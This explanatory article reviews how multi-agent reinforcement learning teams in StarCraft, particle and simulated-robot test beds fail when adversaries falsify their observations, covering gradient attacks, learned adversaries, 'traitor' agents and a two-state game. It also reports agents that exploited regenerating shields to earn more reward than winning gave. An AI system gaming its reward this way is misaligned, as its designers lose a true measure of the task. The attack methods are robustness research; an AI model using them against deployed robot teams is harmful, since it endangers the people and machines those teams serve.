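# Multi-agent reinforcement learning policies under noisy and falsified observations

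## How team policies come to depend on accurate observations

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents (robots, vehicles, game characters) learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on its observations, now usually a neural network. During training, the agents act and collect rewards, and the learning algorithm adjusts their networks to make actions that brought more reward more likely. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards given less weight.

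Most of this training takes place in simulators, which hold the true state of the environment and can pass any part of it to the agents without error. A robot on a factory floor has only an observation, which is whatever its sensors or radio link deliver about the state, and this may be incomplete, noisy or deliberately falsified. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, reviewed the main methods for training teams and concluded that all of them assume agents get the true state during training. That is slightly too strong, since many methods train agents on a partial view of the state. But these methods still assume that the partial view is correct, and this assumption fails outside the simulator.

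### Two robots that must pass each other

The basic formal model is the Markov game, which has a set of agents, a set of states *S*, and a set of actions for each agent. When the agents take the joint action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s*′ with probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), and each agent *i* receives the reward *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*). Agent *i* tries to maximise the expected value of its discounted total reward, which is the sum of γᵗ*r*ᵢ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) over time steps *t* = 0, 1, 2, …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

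Suppose two robots, blue and green, must cross the same floor to reach their goals. The state is the position and velocity of both robots. An action is a change of speed or direction, and the transition rule is the physics of how the robots move. Each step reduces the reward slightly, and a collision reduces it a lot. In a plain Markov game, both robots observe the full state, so the blue robot can learn the shortest path that just misses the green one.

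*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how a small error in an observed position can cause a collision. In the first example, a robot must pass a fixed obstacle, and the best path curves round it, touching its edge. If the sensors report the obstacle slightly to one side, the robot picks a straight line that touches the edge of the reported obstacle and drives into the real one. In the second example, a blue robot and a green robot cross paths. The blue robot again chooses a straight line that looks safe, but moments later it collides with the green robot, which arrives where the blue one did not expect it. The illustrated remedy is to treat the reported position as the centre of a region that contains the true one, and to plan a path that avoids the whole region. When the other robot is moving, the path has to stay clear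 of that region throughout the crossing.

Suppose the robots are discs half a metre wide, so their centres must stay at least 0.5 m apart. When a policy is trained on exact positions, passing at 0.6 m takes slightly longer and has no benefit, so training pushes the gap down towards 0.5 m. If the green robot is then reported as 0.1 m further away than it is, the blue robot tries to pass at 0.4 m and they collide. A policy that keeps a gap of 0.6 m avoids a collision under the same error, but it takes a slightly longer path on every run, even when the observations are accurate.

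A perturbation is the difference between the observation an agent should have received and the one it gets. It changes only what blue does. The green robot stays where it was, and the physics continue from the true state. Clean return is the total reward a team earns when observations are accurate, and robust return is the total it earns under a stated kind and size of perturbation. The 0.5 m policy has the better clean return, while the 0.6 m policy has the better robust return.

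### What each robot can observe

Robots rarely observe the full state, so most research on teams uses a richer model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines it as a game with a single shared reward, a set of possible observations for each agent, and an observation rule *O*(*o* | *a*, *s*′), which gives the probability that the agents receive the joint observation *o* after the joint action *a* leads to state *s*′. In the crossing, each robot might detect the other only within three metres, with a measurement error of a few centimetres.

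A single observation may not be enough to determine the state, so a policy in a Dec-POMDP maps an agent's whole history of observations and actions to its next action. If the green robot passes behind a pillar, the blue robot can still act on where green was and how fast it was moving. Policies that use only the latest observation are common in practice, but Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history.

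Exact solutions can be computed only for tiny problems. Amato counts |*A*| raised to the power |*O*|ᴴ possible policies for an agent with |*A*| actions and |*O*| observations over *H* steps. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, each robot has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies. Researchers therefore learn approximate solutions, and during training they use information that the robots will not have later.

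### Training with more information than the agents will have

Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use any information in the simulator, including the true state and every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined this approach.

The extra information helps because an agent's teammates are learning at the same time, so from its point of view the environment keeps changing. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, point out that the environment becomes stationary once the learner takes all agents' actions into account. They also show that without it, in a game that rewards *N* agents only when they all pick the same one of two actions, the chance that a single trial moves the policies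 in the right direction shrinks in proportion to 0.5ᴺ.

Three algorithms recur in the research on robustness.

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX in full. QMIX gives each agent a network that scores its possible actions based on its own history. A mixing network combines the agents' scores into one estimate of the team's return. Its weights cannot be negative, so the team estimate is highest when each agent picks its own top-scoring action. The mixing network's weights depend on the true state, but the agents no longer need this network once training ends.

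Lowe and colleagues' method, MADDPG, trains two networks per agent. An actor turns the agent's own observation into an action, and a critic estimates the return from the observations and actions of all agents, plus other state information if the simulator provides it. Only the actors are used at run time. Amato reports that MADDPG is no longer widely used, though its centralised critic has become very common.

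MAPPO adapts proximal policy optimisation, a standard single-agent method that limits how far any one update can change a policy. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which each policy takes a local observation as input. A value function that takes global information steadies the learning and is used only in training.

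Accurate information enters all three algorithms in two places. The mixing network, critic or value function receives the true state (or everyone's observations joined together), but a faulty sensor cannot affect it after deployment because it is no longer used. The agents' own networks receive observations both in training and at run time. Those observations are always correct in training, which leaves the policies vulnerable to faulty ones at run time. Yu and colleagues also tested IPPO, a version whose value function takes only local observations, and it did about as well as MAPPO on most StarCraft maps. Removing the true state from the critic therefore has little effect on performance, but it should not be expected to protect against faulty observations, since the IPPO policies still learn from correct local observations.

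During training, QMIX agents occasionally take random actions, and MADDPG adds noise to its agents' actions, so that the agents explore. This exploration leads them to states that their own policies would have avoided. They still observe those states correctly, however, so their networks don't learn how to respond to incorrect observations.

### Missing, noisy and chosen observations

Partial observation gives an agent correct but incomplete information. In the StarCraft test bed, an agent cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one, because neither appears in its observation. The same information is missing in training and in use, so the policy can learn to act without it.

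Random noise adds errors that don't depend on how much harm they would do. An error to the left at one step may be followed by one to the right, so an agent with a memory can reduce the error by averaging its observations. Averaging four independent readings of a stationary object halves the typical error.

Averaging fails when an adversary chooses the perturbations to lower the agents' return, because the errors can then all point in the same direction. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* that even researchers studying natural sensor error often assume an attacker as a stand-in for it and look for the policy with the highest return under the worst possible observations. A Dec-POMDP can model missing and noisy observations, but its observation rule is fixed, so it cannot represent an adversary that adapts to the team.

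If an adversary could report anything, no policy could do better than ignore its sensors. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, usually written ε, which is the largest perturbation allowed under a stated norm. He and colleagues require the false state to lie within a ball of radius ε around the true one. The choice of norm affects how far the false state can be from the truth. Suppose the green robot is at (3.00, 1.00), in metres, and ε is 0.1. Under the maximum norm, each coordinate may shift by up to 0.1, so the reported position can be (3.10, 1.10), which is 0.14 m from the true one. Under the Euclidean norm, the straight-line distance may not exceed 0.1, so (3.06, 1.08) is allowed but (3.10, 1.10) is not. This difference is small for two numbers but grows with the size of the observation. For an observation of 80 numbers, a maximum-norm budget of 0.1 permits a Euclidean distance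 of about 0.9.

Error budgets are hard to compare across test beds because each may scale its observations differently. The StarCraft test bed divides every feature by its maximum. Agents there can see up to nine map units away and shoot up to six, so if nine is the maximum, an error of 0.1 in a scaled distance equals 0.9 map units.

### Three strengths of test

The mildest test adds random noise to the observations, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Gaussian noise has no maximum value, so its budget must be defined as either its spread or a cut-off.

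In a gradient attack, the attacker computes how the policy network's output would change with each number in the observation, then moves each number in the harmful direction by the maximum allowed amount. This is much stronger than random noise of the same size. Suppose a network's score for driving on over braking were the sum of 80 observed features. Random errors of plus or minus 0.1 would mostly cancel, typically shifting the sum by about 0.9. An attacker who moved every feature by 0.1 in the same direction would shift it by 8. The gradient approximates a real network as a weighted sum of its inputs near any given observation.

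Researchers use the gradient for different objectives. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests QMIX teams with an attack that lowers the score of the agent's action. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead look for the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities the most. Both attacks treat each time step separately, and the largest change of action need not do the most damage. For example, a swerve does almost no harm if the robots are still ten metres apart.

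A learned adversary takes the whole episode into account. Researchers train it by reinforcement learning to output a perturbation within the budget at every step, rewarding it for the team's losses. It can introduce an error that looks harmless now because that error brings the robots to a narrow gap where the next one does more damage. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that perturbations compound along a trajectory, which they do not in ordinary supervised learning. For a fixed set of agent policies, the adversary faces an ordinary one-player problem, and Han and colleagues prove that a worst adversary exists if there are finitely many states and actions. Training may well fail to find it, so a team tested only against the attacks that training discovered may have a measured robust return higher than its true worst case.

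Each test can perturb one agent or all of them. Li and colleagues use a budget of 0.1 for all agents and 0.2 for a single agent, and with three strengths this makes six tests. They also measure resilience, the return after the perturbation has stopped. Perturbing "one agent" can mean perturbing the same agent throughout or choosing again at each time step. The noise and gradient attacks in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* pick an agent at random at every time step, so in a team of five, each agent receives a correct observation four times out of five. This is much milder than misleading the same agent from start to finish.

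### Why a team is harder to protect

Agents in a team can each receive a different false observation, so they can disagree with each other as well as be wrong about the state, which a single agent cannot. Han and colleagues give an example with three states and two agents. When the true state is *s*₁, the adversary may show the first agent *s*₁ or *s*₂, and the second agent *s*₁ or *s*₃. If it shows them *s*₂ and *s*₃, both agents are wrong and they also disagree, so any plan that relies on a common view fails. In the crossing, the agents' errors add up. If blue places green 0.1 m too far away, and green makes the same mistake about blue, each gives up 0.1 m of clearance and the gap shrinks by 0.2 m.

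Agents also act on the expectation that their teammates will choose well. QMIX computes the value of each next state by assuming that every agent will then take its own highest-scoring action. A small game that Rashid and colleagues devised for another purpose shows the risk. The first agent's opening move selects one of two reward tables. In the first table, every pair of actions gives the team a reward of 7. In the second, the reward is 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. QMIX learns to choose the second table and aim for the reward of 8.

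If false observations in the second step make one agent choose A by mistake with probability *q*, the expected reward falls to 8 − 7*q*, which is below 7 when *q* exceeds 1/7. If the adversary succeeds every time, the team earns 1 when it could have had 7. Rashid and colleagues compare QMIX with an older method, value decomposition networks, which cannot represent the second table properly and therefore leads to the policy with a safe reward of 7. They count this as a failure, and it is one when observations are accurate, but that policy would be better under an attack that raises *q* above 1/7.

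If blue is misled and crashes in this game, green crashes too, however good green's sensors are. He et al. note that, in general, an agent with misleading information changes the other agents' returns as well as its own. For this reason, an early attack on a StarCraft team perturbed only one member.

### The two common test beds

The particle environments that Lowe and colleagues used for MADDPG are simple two-dimensional worlds of moving discs and fixed landmarks. In cooperative navigation, the task closest to the two robots, agents observe the relative positions of landmarks and of each other, share a reward for having some agent near every landmark, and receive a penalty for collisions. In another task, a speaker observes the colour of the target landmark and a listener has to go there. The listener can learn the colour only from the speaker, so showing the speaker a false colour can send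 the listener to the wrong place even if the listener's own observation is accurate. These environments supply no separate global state, so Yu and colleagues use all agents' combined observations instead. Anyone who perturbs observations during training may therefore also perturb the critic's input.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of the units within its sight range. The team fights an army controlled by the game's own scripts, and the usual score is the share of battles won. On the map 2s3z, two long-range Stalkers and three close-combat Zealots face an identical force. Yu and colleagues report median win rates on this map of 100% for MAPPO and 95.3% for QMIX, both with accurate observations.

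On some SMAC maps, agents can do well without any information about allies or enemies, which is an important weakness for research on observations. Rashid and colleagues list randomness among SMAC's features, since enemy behaviour and the delay between shots vary from run to run. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much this randomness forces a policy to rely on observations. They trained agents that received only their own identity number and the current time step. These blind MAPPO agents did as well as agents with full observations on 2s3z and several other maps. They learned nothing useful on others, such as corridor, where six Zealots must hold a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings.

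On 2s3z, therefore, a policy exists that uses no observations of the battlefield, so falsifying them cannot harm it. A network trained on full observations may still react to them, however, and an attacker can exploit that. A high robust return on such a map may only mean that the team has memorized what to do. The revised test bed of Ellis and colleagues draws new starting positions and a new mix of units for every battle, so that agents have to use their observations.

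## One misled agent in a StarCraft team

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) ran the first experiment on falsified observations in a cooperative team, reported in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. On the map 2s3z, they used QMIX to train a team of two Stalkers and three Zealots until it won almost every battle. They then froze the policies and falsified one Stalker's observations. The other four units still received accurate observations, but the team no longer won any battles.

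The attacker in this experiment has picked the victim in advance. Lin and colleagues compare this to an intruder who gains access to only one machine in a network. The attacker can change the 96 numbers, each between −1 and 1, that make up the Stalker's observation, but cannot directly change its actions, its teammates or the game.

### From a harmful action to a false observation

The attacker learns which action by the victim would hurt the team most, then changes the victim's observation until the victim's network selects that action.

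The attacker finds the harmful action by training a substitute policy for the victim on the negative of the team's reward, while the teammates' policies stay fixed. Later researchers also used learned adversaries like this one to train more robust teams.

QMIX is based on the assumption that every agent will choose well, so its mixing network gives poor estimates when one agent misbehaves. This makes the network unreliable for finding the worst action, even if looking it up there might seem easier.

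The attacker uses the gradients of the victim's network to falsify the observation, so it needs the network's parameters. To learn which action is harmful, it only needs to run the team in its environment. The observation has 96 numbers, which leaves far fewer ways to hide a change than an image with thousands of pixels. Many of the numbers also shift the scores of all actions in the same direction. For example, a Stalker that appears badly hurt can expect less reward whatever it does, so lowering its reported health lowers every score and may leave the same action with the highest score. The attacker therefore has to find changes that raise the target action's score relative to the others.

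The victim's network may also score the most harmful action so low that no modest change to the observation will bring it to the top. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a second version of the adversary with a penalty for choosing actions that score far below the victim's top choice. The victim needs to take the worst possible action only when the team would lose most from it.

### Why frequent mistakes are not enough

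A simpler attack pushes the victim away from its preferred action without targeting a particular alternative. When Lin and colleagues tried this with a standard one-step gradient attack, the team still won 28.7% of its battles. The attack was less harmful than making the victim act at random, which reduced the team's win rate to 3.4%.

The likely reason is that the second-best action is often nearly as good as the best. A Stalker that shoots at the wrong Zealot still does damage, while one that walks away as the fighting starts leaves the team a unit short. Both errors add the same amount to a count of changed actions.

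The learned adversary found a strategy that harmed the team. At the start of the battle, the victim left its team and hid until the others were almost defeated. It then approached the enemy, usually backing away once they had seen it, and they killed it. In some battles it also lured teammates away. When its observations were falsified, the victim behaved in much the same way, with occasional lapses.

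### The random-action control

Before falsifying any observations, Lin and colleagues measured how much harm the victim could do if they controlled its actions directly. They ran 500 battles for each way of choosing the victim's actions.

| How the victim's action is chosen | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its trained policy, with accurate observations | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random from the available actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
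| Worst action according to the mixing network | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest-scoring action in the victim's own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned adversary | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned adversary with the penalty | 9.35 | 0% |

The full attack, which changes only the observation, was nearly as effective as direct control. It cut the reward by 10.62, to about 9.4, and the team won none of its battles. (The paper's abstract gives the win rate without an attack as 98.9%, slightly below the figure in its results.) On average, the absolute changes to the 96 numbers added up to 8.3 (the L1 norm). That is equivalent to moving every number by about 0.09, or moving four of them from one end of their range to the other. The attack took larger steps whenever smaller ones failed, so it had no small fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

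When one agent acted at random, the team's win rate fell by 96 percentage points and its reward by 8.9 points, compared with 99.8 and 10.65 under the strongest adversary. Most of the damage therefore comes from losing one useful unit in an evenly matched battle. For example, the victim that followed its own lowest-scoring actions walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed hidden even after its team had lost. This left four units to fight five, and they won 1% of the time.

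Training the adversary gained the attacker only 0.84 points of reward over a simpler attack. In the simpler attack, which requires no adversary training, Lin and colleagues used false observations to steer the victim towards its own lowest-scoring action. The best version also cut the win rate to 0%, with a smaller average perturbation (6.3) and a reward loss of 9.78. When the attack could change the observation only in small steps, aiming for the lowest-scoring action was far more effective. The team then won 2% of games, compared with more than 80% when the attack aimed for the learned targets, which the small steps often failed to reach.

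Each of these tests with false observations ran for 100 battles. A team with a true win rate of 3.4% would lose all 100 about 3% of the time, so a score of 0% is only weak evidence that an attack does more harm than random actions. The rewards distinguish the attack from random actions more clearly.

The experiment shows that an attacker who can alter only one unit's inputs can take that unit out of the battle and even turn it against its team. But it provides less evidence about whether cooperation makes the other four units fragile, because a team of four may simply be too weak to win.

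### What a reward of 9.4 means

The team earned a reward of 9.4 out of 20 without ever winning. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight imitation of the StarCraft test bed, explains that agents in the original earn points for the damage they do to enemies' health and shields, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The test bed then scales the total so that the maximum is normally 20. On 2s3z, the two enemy Stalkers have 160 points of health and shield each and the three Zealots have 150 each, for a total of 770. The bonuses for kills and winning raise the maximum before scaling to 1,020. A reward of 9.4 therefore corresponds to about 480 points, which a team can earn by wounding every enemy and killing few of them.

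Kill counts from a later study support this reading. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) recorded enemies killed as well as wins and reward. In one of their tests on 2s3z, a losing QMIX team earned a reward of 10.07 but killed an average of only 1.34 of the five enemies.

Some of the damage may also count twice, because the units on 2s3z are Protoss, a race whose shields regenerate. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the creators of the StarCraft test bed, reports that trained agents learned to exploit this. They let enemies recover their shields and then damaged them again, which earned more reward than finishing them off. A high reward therefore doesn't guarantee a win.

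Win rate has the opposite weakness, because a modest loss of strength between evenly matched armies can turn nearly every win into a defeat. Once the rate reaches 0%, it no longer shows which of two attacks does more damage. Reporting wins, reward and kills together avoids most of these problems.

None of the three would reveal damage that the reward leaves out. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked teams that learn to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. In one task, six agents jointly control simulated robot hands that turn an object. Misleading a single agent, by changing each number in its observation by at most 0.06, raised one team's safety cost from 66.1 to 106.5. The team's reward was 530.2, against 526.3 without an attack, so anyone watching only the reward would not have noticed the damage.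 Here too the attack should be compared with random noise, because noise of the same size raised the cost to 95.8. For a team trained with a different algorithm, noise left the cost at zero while the attack raised it to 8.3.

### A traitor compared with a missing teammate

Guo and colleagues built MARLSafe, a set of three tests for cooperative teams, and applied it to QMIX and MAPPO. The state test uses a gradient attack to change each number in the agents' observations by at most 0.05, lowering the score of the action an agent would otherwise take. In the action test, a learned adversary controls one agent, the "traitor", while the others follow their trained policies. The reward test corrupts training by reversing the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each episode. Teams trained this way won no games on either map and mostly ran from the enemy.

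The two maps were 2s3z and 11m, on which 11 Marines fight 11 others. Each figure below is an average over 32 battles.

| Team | Wins, no attack | Wins, state test | Reward, state test | Enemies killed, state test | Wins, traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 2s3z | 96.9% | 9.4% | 11.85 | 1.69 of 5 | 0% |
| MAPPO, 2s3z | 100% | 65.6% | 17.91 | 4.25 of 5 | 0% |
| QMIX, 11m | 100% | 0% | 9.76 | 5.53 of 11 | 6.3% |
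| MAPPO, 11m | 100% | 31.3% | 14.62 | 8.66 of 11 | 0% |

Guo and colleagues write in the paper's text that win rates under the state test are below 15%, but this is true only of QMIX. MAPPO did much better on both maps. The agents' own networks have the same structure under both algorithms, so Guo and colleagues suspect that the centralised network used in training explains the difference. Another possibility is that QMIX agents often give several actions nearly equal scores, so a small perturbation can change which one scores highest. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Small differences also mean little with only 32 battles. A team that loses all 32 could still have a true win rate of up to about 9%, so the QMIX results of 0% and 6.3% on 11m are effectively the same.

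The 11m map helps show whether the other agents fail because they are outnumbered, which 2s3z leaves open. On a standard StarCraft map, 10 trained Marines beat 11 enemies almost every time. On 11m, the team has 10 ordinary Marines and one traitor, and it wins at most 6.3% of its battles, so losing one Marine's firepower cannot explain the defeats. According to Guo and colleagues, the traitor's behaviour affected its teammates' decisions. It hid behind them while they fought, then walked forward to die once they were dead.

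Compared with the 2s3z result, this is better evidence that one bad agent can damage the policies of the rest. But the 10 loyal Marines on 11m had always fought alongside an eleventh, unlike the 10 Marines on the standard map, who had trained as a team of 10. The loyal Marines might have lost even if the eleventh had stood still. A run with an idle Marine in place of the traitor would have shown whether this was true.

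### Predicting where a perturbation leads

Lin and colleagues' adversary needs many practice battles in which it controls the victim. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) replaces this practice with a model of the environment. Its attack, c-MBA, uses a neural network trained on a million recorded transitions to predict the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. At each time step, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that brings the predicted next state closest to a chosen failure state, such as a body height of zero for a walking robot. When no failure state is known, the attacker instead targets the state that followed the lowest reward in the recorded data. This worked about as well as using a chosen failure state, or better.

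The test bed was multi-agent MuJoCo, in which several agents control different joints of one simulated robot. In the Ant task, each of four agents moves one leg. All had trained with MADDPG. With one agent misled and a budget of 0.05 under the maximum norm, c-MBA reduced the team's reward by 66% more than Lin and colleagues' attack, which Pham and colleagues had adapted to continuous actions. It reduced reward by 503% more than Gaussian noise did and 806% more than uniform noise did. These percentages compare losses, so if uniform noise lowered the reward by 100 points, c-MBA lowered it by 906. In one recorded run, the attack flipped the robot onto its back after 440 time steps.

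Noise thus caused about a ninth to a sixth of the damage here, while random actions caused most of it in StarCraft. The two controls differ because small noise on an observation may barely change the action, whereas a random action replaces it completely. Pham and colleagues didn't report what happens when one leg moves at random, so it is unclear how much of c-MBA's damage comes simply from losing the use of a leg.

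A prediction model trained on a fifth of the data, in a single pass, had more than twice the prediction error but produced an attack of similar strength, so an attacker may need only a rough idea of how the environment responds. However, the version with a fixed victim still uses the policy's parameters and looks only one step ahead.

Pham and colleagues also let the attacker choose a victim at each time step, using a second network that learns to divide the perturbation among the agents. On a robot controlled by six agents, one per joint, this cut the reward by 33% more than attacking a fixed agent and 80% more than attacking a random one. In most tasks, switching victims at random did less harm than always attacking the best fixed victim. Tests that pick a random agent at every step may therefore underestimate the harm an attacker could do with a single, well-chosen victim.

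### Choosing the victim without seeing the policy

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, removed the need for the victim's parameters. In their attack, AdapAM, a learned policy uses the game state to choose which agent to mislead at each moment and which action to induce. To find the false observation, the attacker trains stand-in networks to imitate the agents' recorded behaviour and computes a perturbation from a stand-in's gradients. The real agent usually reacts to the perturbed observation in a similar way to the stand-in.

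They tested AdapAM on four StarCraft maps, two football tasks and two particle environments. QMIX teams had the following StarCraft win rates, with each attack active at every time step:

| Map (team size) | No attack | AdapAM, one agent at a time | All agents perturbed | One fixed agent, controlled directly | Lin and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z (9) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 25% |
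| 8m (8) | 100% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 32% |
| bane_vs_bane (24) | 100% | 22% | 16% | 36% | 43% |
| 27m_vs_30m (27) | 94% | 28% | 23% | 39% | 47% |

In both football tasks, AdapAM cut the win rate from 100% to 0%. Chen and colleagues also attacked teams that had faced varied attackers during training, and those teams won between 0% and 29% of their games on the four StarCraft maps.

Under Lin and colleagues' attack, these larger teams still won 25% to 47% of their battles, whereas the team on 2s3z had won none. A single fixed victim matters less in a larger team, which fits the idea that much of the original result came from removing one unit in five. AdapAM did more damage by changing observations than another attacker did by fully controlling one fixed agent. The advantage probably comes from switching victims, because the Marine about to fire the decisive shot may be a different one a second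 later.

Switching between agents also requires more access. The attacker on 2s3z compromised only one unit, but AdapAM must have access to every agent's sensors, even though it attacks only one agent at a time. Its selection policy also needs the full state of the game and practice runs in which it observes the team's reward. "Black-box" here means only that the attacker never sees the agents' networks.

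The comparison with perturbing all agents also needs care. Chen and colleagues attribute that method to MARLSafe but describe it as random perturbation, whereas MARLSafe's own state test follows the gradient. They report that it changed the most altered number by 0.33 to 0.39 on the StarCraft maps, far above MARLSafe's limit of 0.05. AdapAM's changes were 0.12 to 0.19, so the table doesn't compare attacks with equal budgets.

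He, Yu and colleagues (2026) reused the original setting in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, misleading one Stalker in a QMIX team on 2s3z. Each perturbation in their attack depends on earlier ones. Averaged over ten random seeds, the attack reduced both reward and win rate further than five other recent attacks did. Its advantage over an attack designed for cooperative teams was in reward, which is more informative than win rate once a team has almost stopped winning.

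### How well a blind team does

The results on 2s3z are stranger given that Ellis and colleagues found that blind MAPPO teams, whose agents receive only their identity number and the time step, matched sighted ones on that map. If a battle always started in the same way and every action had a predictable result, the best plan would be a fixed list of actions, and no agent would need to observe anything. Several StarCraft maps come close to this. Blind MAPPO teams also matched sighted ones on 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. On other maps they did worse but still won a substantial share of battles. There were only four maps on which neither blind MAPPO nor blind QMIX learned a good policy.

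They also tested how much QMIX's estimate of the team's return depends on observations. They hid every feature of the state and the observations, then trained a new network to reproduce the estimates of a fully trained one. On one of the hard maps, the new network's typical error was 5% to 10% of the average estimate for most of the battle and about 15% at its worst, so the time step alone was nearly enough to tell how well the battle was going.

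On 2s3z, then, Lin and colleagues' team lost every battle because of false inputs that the task hardly needs. This is plausibly because battles on this map unfold in much the same way every time. During training, the network sees a narrow range of observations at each time step, and the true observation always fits the time step. The network therefore doesn't learn which of the two to rely on, or what to do when an observation falls outside the usual range. It can come to depend on its 96 inputs even though a list of moves would have been enough.

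Two details weaken the comparison. Lin and colleagues attacked QMIX on 2s3z, but Ellis and colleagues have no blind QMIX result for that map because they trained blind QMIX teams only on maps that blind MAPPO had not fully solved. The blind policies also still received the game's list of available actions. A unit can attack an enemy only within shooting range, so this list partly reveals where the enemies are. An attacker who alters only the observation features would leave that information intact.

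The win rate of a blind policy is still a useful baseline for any robustness score. A blind MAPPO team wins nearly every battle on 2s3z, so the MAPPO team that won 65.6% under MARLSafe's state test would have done better to ignore its observations, even though it far outperformed QMIX, which won 9.4%. High blind win rates are also a problem on 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, two of the four StarCraft maps used to test AdapAM, and they matter when comparing defences on StarCraft too.

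The blind-team baseline is much lower on maps such as corridor and in the randomised battles of SMACv2, where Ellis and colleagues found that blind teams did not learn a good policy on any map. A team that keeps winning on these maps under attack must still be getting useful information from its observations.

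## A two-state game with no policy best from every start

Nobody can compute the best policy for a StarCraft battle, so when a team with falsified observations loses, it is hard to tell how much better another policy could have done. A game with only two states can be solved by hand. Han and colleagues built one in which false observations prevent any policy from being best from both starting states. A policy that does as well as possible from one does badly from the other.

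### Rules of the game

Two agents share one reward, and each chooses action *a*₁ or *a*₂. All that matters is whether they choose the same action.

| True state | Agents act | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | alike | 1 | *s*₂ |
| *s*₁ | differently | 0 | *s*₁ |
| *s*₂ | alike | 0 | *s*₁ |
| *s*₂ | differently | 1 | *s*₂ |

The team always moves to the other state when its agents choose the same action, and stays where it is when they choose different ones. The discount factor is 0.99, so a team that earned a reward of 1 at every step would have a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

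Each agent has its own adversary, which knows the true state and reports either *s*₁ or *s*₂ to the agent. The agents act only on the latest report and cannot communicate.

Han and colleagues call the general model a state-adversarial Markov game. It is a Markov game with a shared reward and, for each true state *s*, a set of states that each adversary may report. This set always includes *s*. In the two-state game it contains both states, so the perturbation budget does not restrict what the adversaries can report.

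### What four policies earn

With accurate observations, the agents should act alike in *s*₁ and differently in *s*₂. For example, agent 1 can always choose *a*₁, while agent 2 chooses *a*₁ when it sees *s*₁ and *a*₂ when it sees *s*₂. The team then earns a reward at every step, and its return is 100 from either state.

Suppose the adversaries swap the two states in the agents' observations. In *s*₁, agent 2 sees *s*₂ and chooses *a*₂, so the agents act differently, earn nothing and stay in *s*₁. In *s*₂, agent 2 sees *s*₁ and chooses *a*₁, so the agents act alike, earn nothing and move to *s*₁. The return is therefore 0 from either state. Misleading agent 2 alone would have the same effect, because agent 1 ignores its observations.

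If both agents choose at random with equal probability, they act alike half the time, whatever they see. They earn a reward with probability 0.5 at every step, for an expected return of 50 from either state.

A team can also ignore its observations by fixing each agent's action in advance. If agent 1 always chooses *a*₁ and agent 2 always chooses *a*₂, their actions always differ. Their return is then 100 from *s*₂, but from *s*₁ they stay in that state and earn 0. If both always choose *a*₁, they alternate between the states and earn a reward at every other step. Their return is 1/(1 − 0.99²) = 50.25 from *s*₁ and 0.99 times that, or 49.75, from *s*₂, where the first reward comes one step later.

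| Policy | Accurate observations, from *s*₁ / *s*₂ | Worst false observations, from *s*₁ / *s*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Alike in *s*₁, differently in *s*₂ | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Random | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Always differently | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Always alike | 50.25 / 49.75 | 50.25 / 49.75 |

No policy has the highest worst-case return from both states. To earn 100 from *s*₂, the agents must choose different actions from each other at every step, whatever the adversaries report. The adversaries can make the same reports in *s*₁, where the agents will then also choose different actions and earn 0. Random play earns 50 from *s*₁, so a policy that is best from *s*₂ cannot be best from *s*₁.

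A team that observes the true state and shares a reward doesn't face this conflict. It can choose the best joint action in each state separately, which gives a deterministic policy that is best from every start. In the two-state game, no deterministic policy does at least as well as random play from both states, although "always alike" comes within 0.25 of it.

### The robust agent policy

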